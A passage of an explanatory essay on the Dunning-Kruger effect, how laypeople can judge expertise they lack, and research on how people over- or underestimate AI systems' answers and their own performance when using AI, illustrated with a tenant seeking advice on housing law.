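Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, think that the motive works differently, and that poor performers avoid recognising their failure because it would make them feel bad about themselves. After people had finished a task with visual puns, the researchers varied how relevant the task seemed to them as men or women. Poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. This is compatible with the results on money, because a person who has persuaded herself that she did well would not lower her estimate for $100. But the lower estimates in this study may have nothing to do with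 protecting self-esteem, because people may also expect to be worse at a task that seems less relevant to them.

### Tests designed to separate the explanations

To find out whether poor performers have less insight, researchers need to measure how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, not only their total scores and overall estimates.

In 2019, Robert McIntosh and colleagues tested how well people judge their own performance on two simple tasks, pointing at a dot and remembering where a dot had been. After each attempt, people said whether they thought they had hit the target. Those who were worse at the task were also somewhat worse at telling hits from misses, as the dual burden predicts. But it was unclear whether this difference was big enough to cause their overestimation. The dual burden is also less plausible for pointing than for grammar, since a person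 can see that she has missed without being able to aim better.

Three years later, McIntosh and colleagues turned to reasoning puzzles, for which the dual-burden account should hold if it holds anywhere. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, people rated their confidence in each answer. Poor performers were worse at discriminating between their right and wrong answers, but once the researchers allowed for skill, their metacognitive efficiency was equal to that of good performers. Poor performers were also less confident overall. The familiar pattern of over- and underestimation came almost entirely from the test scores themselves, and very little of it came from differences in metacognition. McIntosh and colleagues describe the result as a refutation of the dual-burden account.

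Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) began with a model like Moore and Healy's, in which people sensibly combine their prior expectation with their impression of how they did on the test. Suppose everyone expects to be in the 65th percentile and gives equal weight to that expectation and to a roughly accurate impression. Someone actually in the 15th percentile will guess the 40th, and someone in the 95th will guess the 80th. This produces a Dunning-Kruger pattern even though the two people have equal insight.

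Jansen and colleagues then compared this model with one in which people who know less are also worse at telling whether each answer is right. In the second model, poor performers have a vaguer impression of how they did, so they rely more on their expectations, and the line relating guessed to actual scores is flatter at the low end. The two models' predictions are too similar for small studies to distinguish, so Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and found that the second model fitted better.

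The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that people who know less have more trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Skill and self-knowledge* adds that this can be explained without a separate defect in metacognition, because someone with little information about the questions also has little information about her answers. Kruger and Dunning made a similar argument in 1999, that the knowledge needed to answer correctly is also the knowledge needed to judge whether an answer is correct. The remaining disagreement is about how much this difficulty contributes to overestimation. Jansen and colleagues needed it to explain the shape of their data, but it could still account for only a small part of a 50-point error.

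Jan Magnus and Anatoly Peresetsky (2022) modelled students' predictions of their exam grades, taking into account that grades have a lowest and a highest possible value. A student near the bottom of the scale has little room to guess too low and a lot of room to guess too high. With these limits included, their model fitted the data almost perfectly without assuming that weak students had less insight. The dual burden is therefore unnecessary for explaining these data, though it could still be true. Jansen and colleagues have the stronger design on this point because they tested rival models against the same data.

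Another question about second-order ignorance is whether poor performers know that their estimates are unreliable. In 2011, Tyler Miller and Lisa Geraci found that weak students who overestimated their exam results were less confident in their estimates than strong students were, and called them "unskilled but aware". *Unskilled and unaware*, an article from 2024, reports that among low performers, confidence in the estimates increased with the size of the error. These findings can both be true, because weak students may be less confident than strong students on average, while those with the largest errors are the most confident among the weak students.

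Recent survey data also suggest that people rely on general beliefs about themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) compared how Canadian adults rated their own performance in an international skills assessment with their measured skills, and found that the two were only loosely related. Among people with equal skills, men and university graduates were more likely to rate their performance higher than their scores justified. They presumably already had higher expectations, as Jansen and colleagues' model would suggest. However, the comparison was not designed to test the dual burden and does not show whether people could tell which of their answers were wrong.

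### What survives

Poor performers overestimate themselves both inside and outside laboratories, and they misjudge their scores as well as how they compare with others. In four of the studies by Ehrlinger and colleagues, the bottom quarter of participants thought they had got 60 per cent of the questions right on average, but they had got only 38 per cent right.

Weak students' error is smaller than the famous figures suggest. On the psychology exam, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 8.4 points out of 40, or by 7.2 after the correction for luck. The class as a whole overestimated by 3.5 points, so about half of the corrected error was optimism that weak students shared with the rest of the class, and a little under 4 points was specific to them. That is still enough to matter to someone close to failing. The gap of 50 percentile points is a poor measure of how little insight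 weak students have, because much of it depends on what they believe about their classmates.

Shared optimism, weak information about one's rank and the limits of the scale can produce most of the pattern, even if low performers' metacognition is no weaker than anyone else's. There is decent evidence that people who know less are also worse at spotting their own wrong answers, and the training study shows that knowledge can correct this. But this difficulty seems to follow directly from knowing less. The evidence does not support the popular idea that incompetent people have an additional blindness about themselves that competent people lack.

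### Why the studies only partly apply to unfamiliar fields

Most people in these studies had some experience of the subject. The Cornell students had written English for years, and nearly all the gun owners had taken a course in firearm safety. Kruger and Dunning think the effect requires a minimum of knowledge, enough for a person to believe she can produce a right answer. They give the example of translating Slovenian proverbs, which most people easily recognise they can't do. On such tasks, people tend to rate themselves below others if they misjudge themselves at all.

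Kruger and Dunning add that people can also recognise their failures when a task takes more than knowledge. A golfer who understands the game can still see that she has hit a bad shot. Legal questions are more like grammar, since nothing visible happens when a tenant gets one wrong.

Whether the effect applies to her therefore depends on whether housing law seems as foreign to her as Slovenian. If it does, she will say that she does not know. But she has signed leases, paid deposits and moved out of flats before, so she may well have the minimum knowledge the effect requires. On a test about ending a lease, she could easily choose "the tenant may leave once the rent is paid" and feel sure of it.

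As in the experiments on confidence, everyone who took these tests could see the questions. A student who thinks she got 14 out of 20 right may be wrong about her score, but unlike the tenant, she knows how many questions there are.

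## Judging expertise one does not have

A person who recognises that she is a novice, as the tenant did, still has to find an expert. Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927) contains an argument that no novice can identify one.

### The doctor and the impostor

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias tells Socrates that temperance is self-knowledge. They agree that a temperate person could tell what he knows and does not know, and could judge the same about other people (167a). People with this ability would never attempt what they did not know how to do, but would leave it to those who knew, and households and cities would run without error (171d–172a).

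Socrates doubts that anyone could have it just by understanding what knowledge is. People know health through medicine and buildings through the builder's art, so someone who understood only knowledge in general might tell that a man knew something, but not what he knew. Socrates applies this to doctors:

1. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one has to examine him on the subject of medicine, which is health and disease.
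2. This means finding out whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right.
3. Nobody can find out either of these things without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor.

The third premise is plausible if one considers only what the doctor says. In Kruger and Dunning's study, students who were weak at grammar had trouble recognising answers better than their own. But the premise is false of what the doctor does, because a patient who knows no medicine can still observe the results of treatment, such as the end of a fever. Socrates says earlier in the dialogue that medicine produces health and building produces houses (165c–d). Critias objects that geometry has no such product, and Socrates agrees. The premise is therefore much harder to reject for geometry than for medicine.

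Results can still mislead patients. Most colds clear up without treatment, so an impostor who treats colds will seem to cure them. To judge him fairly, a patient would need to compare many of his cases with untreated ones. She also learns the result only after taking the medicine.

The first premise is also doubtful. A patient can ask where a doctor trained or what other doctors think of him without testing his medical knowledge.

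### Deferring instead of thinking for oneself

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that laypeople who defer to an expert are often more rational than those who try to learn enough to judge the answer themselves, as the tenant might by studying law.

Everyone holds many beliefs without having the evidence for them, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig argues that this can be rational because a layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and research. They add nothing to the evidence about smoking, but they make the belief reasonable, even for someone who could not understand the studies. Otherwise, Hardwig points out, people's beliefs would become less rational the more their society knew.

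A person who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with crude, untested opinions. Hardwig says that a patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his illness. He may raise objections, but the doctor is better able to judge them, and the patient may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to him. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in it.

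He says a layperson may still refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can check the argument itself. If the experts disagree and a layperson cannot rank them, she should suspend judgement or accept that her choice has no rational basis.

Hardwig has a strong case against amateur diagnosis, but his argument applies only once a person has good reason to think her adviser is an expert. He admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other doctors about a doctor still means relying on doctors. He replies that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layperson's own, which is plausible for a mediocre doctor but not for an impostor. Reading up can also help a person who intends to defer. If the tenant had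 read a page about leases, she might have asked about notice.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other while remaining a novice. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and has good eyesight. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

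Suppose two solicitors disagree in front of the tenant about whether she owes rent. She cannot check most of what they say about the law, but she can watch how they argue. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. She may also notice that one has contradicted himself. As Ballantyne (2019) observes in *Epistemic Trespassing*, Socrates could expose contradictions in what people said without necessarily having expertise in their subject. However, she cannot tell whether a quick answer is correct. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

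Credentials show that established members of a field think a person has mastered its methods and basic facts. If the field is unreliable, credentials are therefore weak evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman reports a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A novice can use this information without knowing anything about cancer. But she cannot tell from it which papers were wrong, and the companies may have paid for research on more promising drugs. Sometimes both experts have something to gain. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder for her to notice, for example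 if researchers who compete for money all exaggerate their evidence.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can use it even if she could not tell whether the expert's answers were right when they were given, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a driver who could not have repaired her car can tell that it now starts. There are so many wrong ways to repair a car that a mechanic who keeps succeeding is unlikely to be guessing. Once a novice has identified some experts in this way, she also has reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

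Luck is a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions. If 1,000 people guess the answers to five of them, about 31 will get all five right, and a novice who hears only about those 31 will be impressed. Goldman concedes that a novice often cannot find a track record at all. Jurors, for instance, cannot investigate the witnesses themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reach better justified judgements when experts conflict.

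### Why agreement may add little

Goldman argues that if ten lawyers tell the tenant she must give notice, this may be no better evidence than if one does. His examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, and a rumour that a person hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

Let H be the claim that she must give notice, X the event that one lawyer asserts H, and Y the event that another lawyer does. When the tenant hears the first lawyer, she should multiply her odds on H by

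P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

When the second lawyer agrees, she should multiply them again by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The second ratio is the probability that the second lawyer agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability that she agrees when the first is wrong. If she always agrees, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her agreement is no evidence that the first lawyer is right. The ratio is also 1 if she agrees 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Her agreement is evidence only if she would sometimes have noticed that the first lawyer was wrong.

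Suppose the tenant initially thinks H 50 per cent likely, and each lawyer gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the first lawyer says H is true, the tenant should think it 80 per cent likely. How much she should revise that estimate after hearing the second lawyer depends on how that lawyer reached her view.

| How the second lawyer reaches her view | Second ratio | Probability of H |
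|---|---|---|
| Always works it out independently | 4 | 94% |
| Copies the first lawyer half the time | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies the first lawyer | 1 | 80% |

If a hundred more lawyers copied the first, the probability would still be 80 per cent. But the second lawyer does not have to start from scratch. She could listen to the first lawyer's reasons, look for mistakes and find none.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replies that people in the same field often learn from the same teachers and colleagues. He accepts that near-unanimity among scientists who criticise each other is good evidence, but doubts that a novice can learn much from a small majority, because the minority might be more reliable or more independent.

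Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be cautious about the principle is that having followers can be evidence of expertise. If competent people are good at choosing whom to follow, a lawyer whom many of them follow is probably better than average. But the tenant would have to know that the followers were competent, so counting them does not solve her problem.

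### Bridges and moral philosophy

Results help a novice more in some fields than in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can tell whether it succeeds, and "subtle" if only people with the skill can. He cannot judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but he can see that planes rarely crash. That gives him a reason to trust the field, and therefore its licences.

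A bridge is a similar case. People who drive across it every day know that it stands, even if they know nothing about engineering. This rules out the worst incompetence, though it does not tell them whether the bridge cost twice what it should have or whether it will last another 50 years. Readers of moral philosophy have no such test. If a reader disagrees with a work's conclusion, the fault may lie in the argument or in her own moral judgement. Nguyen points out that an immoral person would not recognise good moral advice.

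Outsiders can assess some subtle fields through obvious ones. They cannot judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test it directly or through another field. He thinks morality and art are likely examples, though he does not insist on either. Fields whose tests are obscure or slow, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, fall between the extremes.

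Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless on a cognitive island, because only people who do not need it could identify the experts. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, because someone with fairly good moral judgement can find a better adviser and learn from him. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes his views worse, and then use those views to choose the next one. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Even a diligent and sincere person can end up in one, because he chooses advisers with the same judgement he is trying to improve.

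A tenant who acts on bad advice about housing law may discover the mistake when she receives a demand for rent that she cannot overlook. However, the demand comes late, and if the landlord does not bother to claim the money, the bad advice will look good. The tenant also moves out too rarely to build up a record of how reliable her advisers are.

### When expertise misleads its owner

Expertise in one field can make people worse at recognising their ignorance of another. Ballantyne calls people epistemic trespassers if they are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Pauling would not have been trespassing if he had only repeated what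 those experts said.

Pauling could reasonably think he was good at science, and much of what he knew must have seemed relevant to vitamins. A person with no scientific training would have had less reason to trust their own opinion. Pauling's Nobel Prize in Chemistry could mislead the public too, because it was a real credential, but in a different subject.

Sometimes trespassing is hard to avoid. *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Ballantyne's idea of a hybridised question, which needs evidence and skills from several fields. For instance, the question of how to move the American electricity grid to renewable energy involves both engineering and climatology. An engineer knows more about it than most people but is still trespassing if she answers it alone. She could avoid this by working with a climatologist.

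Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a justified trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how. Outsiders therefore still face the novice's original problem.

It also matters whether the other field deserves any deference. Ballantyne thinks he may dismiss astrology because its methods are unreliable, even though astrologers have skills he lacks. A reader of the LessWrong post objects that this will convince only people who already think the methods are unreliable, and that people could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. The objection is fair if the critic has only his opinion of the field, but when astrologers make definite predictions, outsiders can check them.

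The novelist Michael Crichton described a related failure, which he called "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. A reader finds many mistakes in a newspaper article about her own field, then turns the page and trusts the same paper's report on a field she does not know. Crichton's account is anecdotal, and he gave no data on how often people do this.

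Whether such a reader makes a mistake depends on how similar the two articles are. Suppose she thinks that a newspaper is equally likely to be careful, with serious mistakes in 10 per cent of its articles, or careless, with serious mistakes in 50 per cent. Before reading anything, she should put the probability that a given article contains serious mistakes at 30 per cent. If she finds them in one article, she should raise this to about 43 per cent for the next. She would have less reason to raise it if the newspaper had excellent foreign correspondents and nobody who understood physics. In either case, her own field is useful because she can check the newspaper's record there directly.

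### Treating ignorance as error

People can also go wrong by treating an ignorant adviser's choice as evidence against the answer he picks. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and has to choose between two answers will be right about half the time, so his choice is no evidence for either. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, tested whether people make this mistake.

In one experiment, 101 people answered 20 difficult history questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they saw the answer of a previous participant, whom the researchers described as either an expert or completely ignorant of history. Both sources were right half the time. People agreed with the expert on 8.1 questions out of 10 and with the ignorant person on 4.4, slightly fewer than the 5 expected if they had ignored that person's answers.

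In another study, 157 students estimated how many of ten questions about art and culture an expert and someone ignorant of the subject would each get right. Their average estimates were 8.0 for the expert and 2.75 for the ignorant person. Vaz and Mata then checked whether people simply misunderstand chance. They asked 191 people how often someone would correctly guess a coin toss, and how often someone who knew nothing about art history would answer a question correctly.

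| Task | Average estimate out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Guessing coin tosses | 4.55 |
| Answering questions in ignorance | 4.03 |

The estimate for coin tosses was also below 5, so almost half of the shortfall for art history may have had nothing to do with ignorance. In a similar experiment with 198 people, the estimates were 4.57 for choosing between sealed envelopes and 4.30 for answering in ignorance. In both experiments, more than half of the participants correctly estimated 5 for the ignorant person. The bias therefore seems real but fairly small when people are not looking at particular questions.

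Going against an ignorant person's answer may also be reasonable outside the laboratory. Vaz and Mata told participants that the person was ignorant, but real novices often have wrong ideas rather than no ideas. On deceptive questions, such as those Koriat studied, people who do not know the answer tend to choose the wrong one. Vaz and Mata accept that this strategy could be a good one on tricky problems.

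Suppose the tenant's neighbour, who knows no law, tells her that she does not have to give notice. If he is guessing, she should ignore him. If he is repeating a common misconception, his answer is some evidence that she does have to give notice. To tell which he is doing, she would have to know what people commonly get wrong about housing law.

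## How people judge AI systems in fields they do not know

The tenant can draw on a lifetime of dealing with people to judge her neighbour's advice. That experience helps her less with the AI system that told her she could leave. Such systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Some of the signs she uses to judge human advisers mean much less when a language model produces them.

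### Cues that work for people

Few people can give a detailed, well-organised explanation of housing law without having studied it, so fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Suppose 90 per cent of people who know the answer to the tenant's question could explain it fluently, but only 20 per cent of those who do not. If the tenant thinks an adviser is 50 per cent likely to know, a fluent explanation should raise her estimate to 82 per cent. A language model, however, writes fluently about almost anything. If its answers are fluent 99 per cent of the time when they are right and 95 per cent of the time when they are wrong, a fluent answer should raise her estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent.

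Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, points out that a novice's essay normally reads like a novice's, but with an AI system's help it can read like an expert's.

Fluency can also stop people from checking an AI system's answers. Difficulty usually prompts people to slow down and think again, and according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers remove that signal, especially for novices. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may give high ratings to features of an AI tutor that hinder their learning, because fluency feels like understanding. The argument is inferred from older research on learning, but it is a good reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence that the answers are good.

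When an AI system's answer leaves out a rule, nothing in the answer alerts the tenant. A solicitor who sees departing tenants every week would probably mention a notice requirement if one applied, so her silence would be some evidence that none did. The tenant does not know whether the AI system mentions such rules as reliably. Most experiments on how people judge AI answers do not capture this problem, because they use questions with a single right answer.

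### From one answer to the next

People usually learn the easy parts of a subject before the hard parts, so a solicitor who can explain a difficult clause can probably explain a simple one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives examples where this reasoning fails for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model answered a question about income and saving correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of football players who were swapping positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

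Because of this unevenness, people may get worse results from a more capable model. Suppose one model answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Another can do the same arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to ask the weaker model only about arithmetic, where it is always right. When she sees the stronger one solve a multivariable calculus problem, she assumes it can do any mathematics. If she then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

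Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two models are each right on some questions and wrong on others, and one can answer everything the other can, there is always some way of choosing questions for each that gives the weaker model the higher share of right answers. The proof shows only that this can happen. It also doesn't count the benefit to the user of the additional questions the stronger model answers correctly, which may outweigh the harm from its mistakes.

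Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise about a language model's abilities by collecting 18,972 judgements online, using questions from 79 sets of test questions in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. They did not change it for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so people do not assume, for example, that a model that knows about a television comedy can also do arithmetic.

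Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these judgements and used its predictions to compare eight larger models. They scored each from 0 to 1 by how well its right and wrong answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, with a score of 0.569. But it did worst when mistakes counted as heavily as they would for someone who acts on an answer only if she is 99 per cent sure. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

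That conclusion rests on a tiny difference. At the 99 per cent threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, because mistakes are weighted so heavily. Both scores imply that people would have given those wrong answers a slightly better than 60 per cent chance of being right. The results are therefore better evidence that people are too confident in models' wrong answers in general than that stronger models mislead them more. All eight models are now old, and later experiments have looked more closely at what happens when people read a model's reasons or work with it themselves.

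### Longer explanations and more confidence

An explanation might help a novice see whether an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first of two experiments, 122 of them each saw 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

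The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Users do not normally see this probability. The researchers measured discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Participants' confidence |
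|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

Participants could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which were right. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Participants could not have known that the questions were harder for the models than usual. Juslin and colleagues criticised older research on overconfidence for the same reason. But the choice of questions does not explain the poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, since a mixture of easy and hard questions should make it easier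 to guess which answers are wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

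The phrases shifted people's confidence in the right direction. In cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They did not answer more of the exam questions correctly themselves, since learning that an answer is doubtful does not tell a novice what the right answer is.

### Overrating oneself with AI

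People who use an AI system also have to judge the results they get with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Jansen and colleagues had used the same problems, without AI, in their work on the Dunning-Kruger effect. Each problem in the 2024 study appeared next to a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, which participants had to consult at least once before answering. They rated their confidence in every answer and estimated their total score at the end.

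On average, the participants solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. The 3,543 people in the earlier study solved an average of 9.5. The participants were almost as confident when they were wrong, averaging 77 out of 100, as when they were right, averaging 82.

Participants may have misjudged ChatGPT as much as themselves. It solved an average of 13.7 problems on its own, but they thought afterwards that it would have solved 17.7. (A few must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the groups whose answers show no sign of this gave similar averages.) Someone who believes ChatGPT gets nearly 18 problems right, and who mostly follows its answers, has good reason to expect to get about 17 right herself.

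Many participants mostly followed ChatGPT. The researchers classed 59 per cent as relying heavily on it, based on the participants' own descriptions, and set aside about three-quarters of all prompts as probable copies of the problems. According to Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The average in this first study was 2.4, so some people must have sent many more.

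Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared, which is hard to see in the averages:

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 |

The lowest group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest by only 1.7. However, nobody could sensibly estimate more than 20, so the best performers had less room to be too optimistic. The researchers used a statistical model that allows for this. In it, the share of problems a person thinks she solved is

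Φ((skill + bias) / noise).

The function Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the number in brackets into a share between 0 and 1. Bias is optimism that everyone in the group shares. Noise above 1 makes people's estimates depend less on their skill, which produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The researchers estimated a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78 for the earlier study without AI, and a bias of 0.45 and noise of 1.01 for the people using ChatGPT.

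With noise at about 1, only the shared optimism remains. A bias of 0.45 leads someone who solved 10.8 problems to expect 14.2, and someone who solved 16 to expect 18.0. The weaker person's error is larger even though both are equally optimistic. On this analysis, everyone became more optimistic with AI, and the weaker performers had no less insight than the stronger ones. ChatGPT had also made people's scores so similar that few differences in skill remained. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did.

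The researchers ran a second study with 452 people to address a weakness in the first, which had compared AI users with an earlier group. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that one group used AI and the other did not, and that everyone could earn a bonus by estimating their score correctly. The AI users again scored higher, but they overestimated their scores at every level of skill, despite the bonus. The group without AI showed the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern.

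Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but Aalto University overstates this result when it describes it as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no reliable relationship with overestimation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may do the same on a test.

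Koch argues from studies like these that AI separates four things that normally go together: the quality of what people produce, how well they understand it, how good they think they are, and how well calibrated they are. The tenant could send her landlord a letter that reads like a solicitor's without understanding the law in it. Koch cites a field experiment in which students with a GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice but 17 per cent worse in a later test without it. A tutor with safeguards for learning largely prevented the later loss.

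Koch thinks people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with AI. This is plausible for letters and essays, but it fits the logic problems less well, because participants only picked answers from a list and had no polished work of their own to judge themselves by. Their high opinion of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

### When experts judge the work

Experts can often see faults in AI work that a novice could not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers who had written two unpublished papers on AI. They gave each paper's research question to an AI agent, a language model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough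 for a leading conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper. Because their own work was unpublished, the agent could not look up their findings.

The agents did all the programming without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, found conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and thought the papers failed to show what they added to comparable earlier work. An outsider could hardly notice that last fault without knowing the earlier work. The authors also found the writing dense and unclear, but an outsider might blame her own lack of training for not understanding it.

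Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI agent had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results, so the failures were probably not peculiar to one system. But no novices rated the papers, and Steyvers and colleagues did not compare their participants with experts, so neither study shows how differently experts and novices would judge the same answer.

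Even reviewers from the same field can disagree widely. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Conference reviewers have also approved AI-written work. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the threshold for a conference workshop. Its reviewers had not spent months on the question, but the paper and the system were also different, so the contrast proves little. Acceptance is a credential of the kind Goldman discusses, and it is less trustworthy if a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

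Experts can misjudge AI in their own work too. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had the expertise to check the code, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

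### Underrating AI systems

Someone who relies on METR's 2025 result today may make the opposite mistake. When METR continued the research with newer tools, its estimates in early 2026 suggested that developers worked faster with AI. METR considered these estimates unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, which affected who took part and what they worked on. Still, the slowdown METR found in 2025 is poor evidence about current tools.

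Most findings about AI systems go out of date. GPT-3.5 got about half of the questions right in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and GPT-4o solved about two-thirds of the logic problems, but newer models have replaced both. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations from 2026 in which AI agents outperformed human experts on narrower research tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a small language model train faster. Their own rejected papers show what two models could do in 2026, and the researchers plan to test newer ones.

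Experts can also rely on old impressions. A housing lawyer who tried GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found serious mistakes was a better judge of it than a tenant would have been. But if she has not tried a newer system since, her opinion is no more up to date than the tenant's. She may hold it more firmly, because she found the mistakes herself.

People can also conclude too much from a single failure. Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would change their expectations about another question 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but only 32 per cent after a right one. This can be sensible, since people learn more from a mistake if they expected the model to be right. But it can mislead them when they reason from easy questions to hard ones. Llama 2 failed at arithmetic but correctly answered the question about income and saving, whereas a person who cannot do simple arithmetic almost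 certainly cannot do economics. A user who had seen the arithmetic first might have ignored the correct answer about saving.

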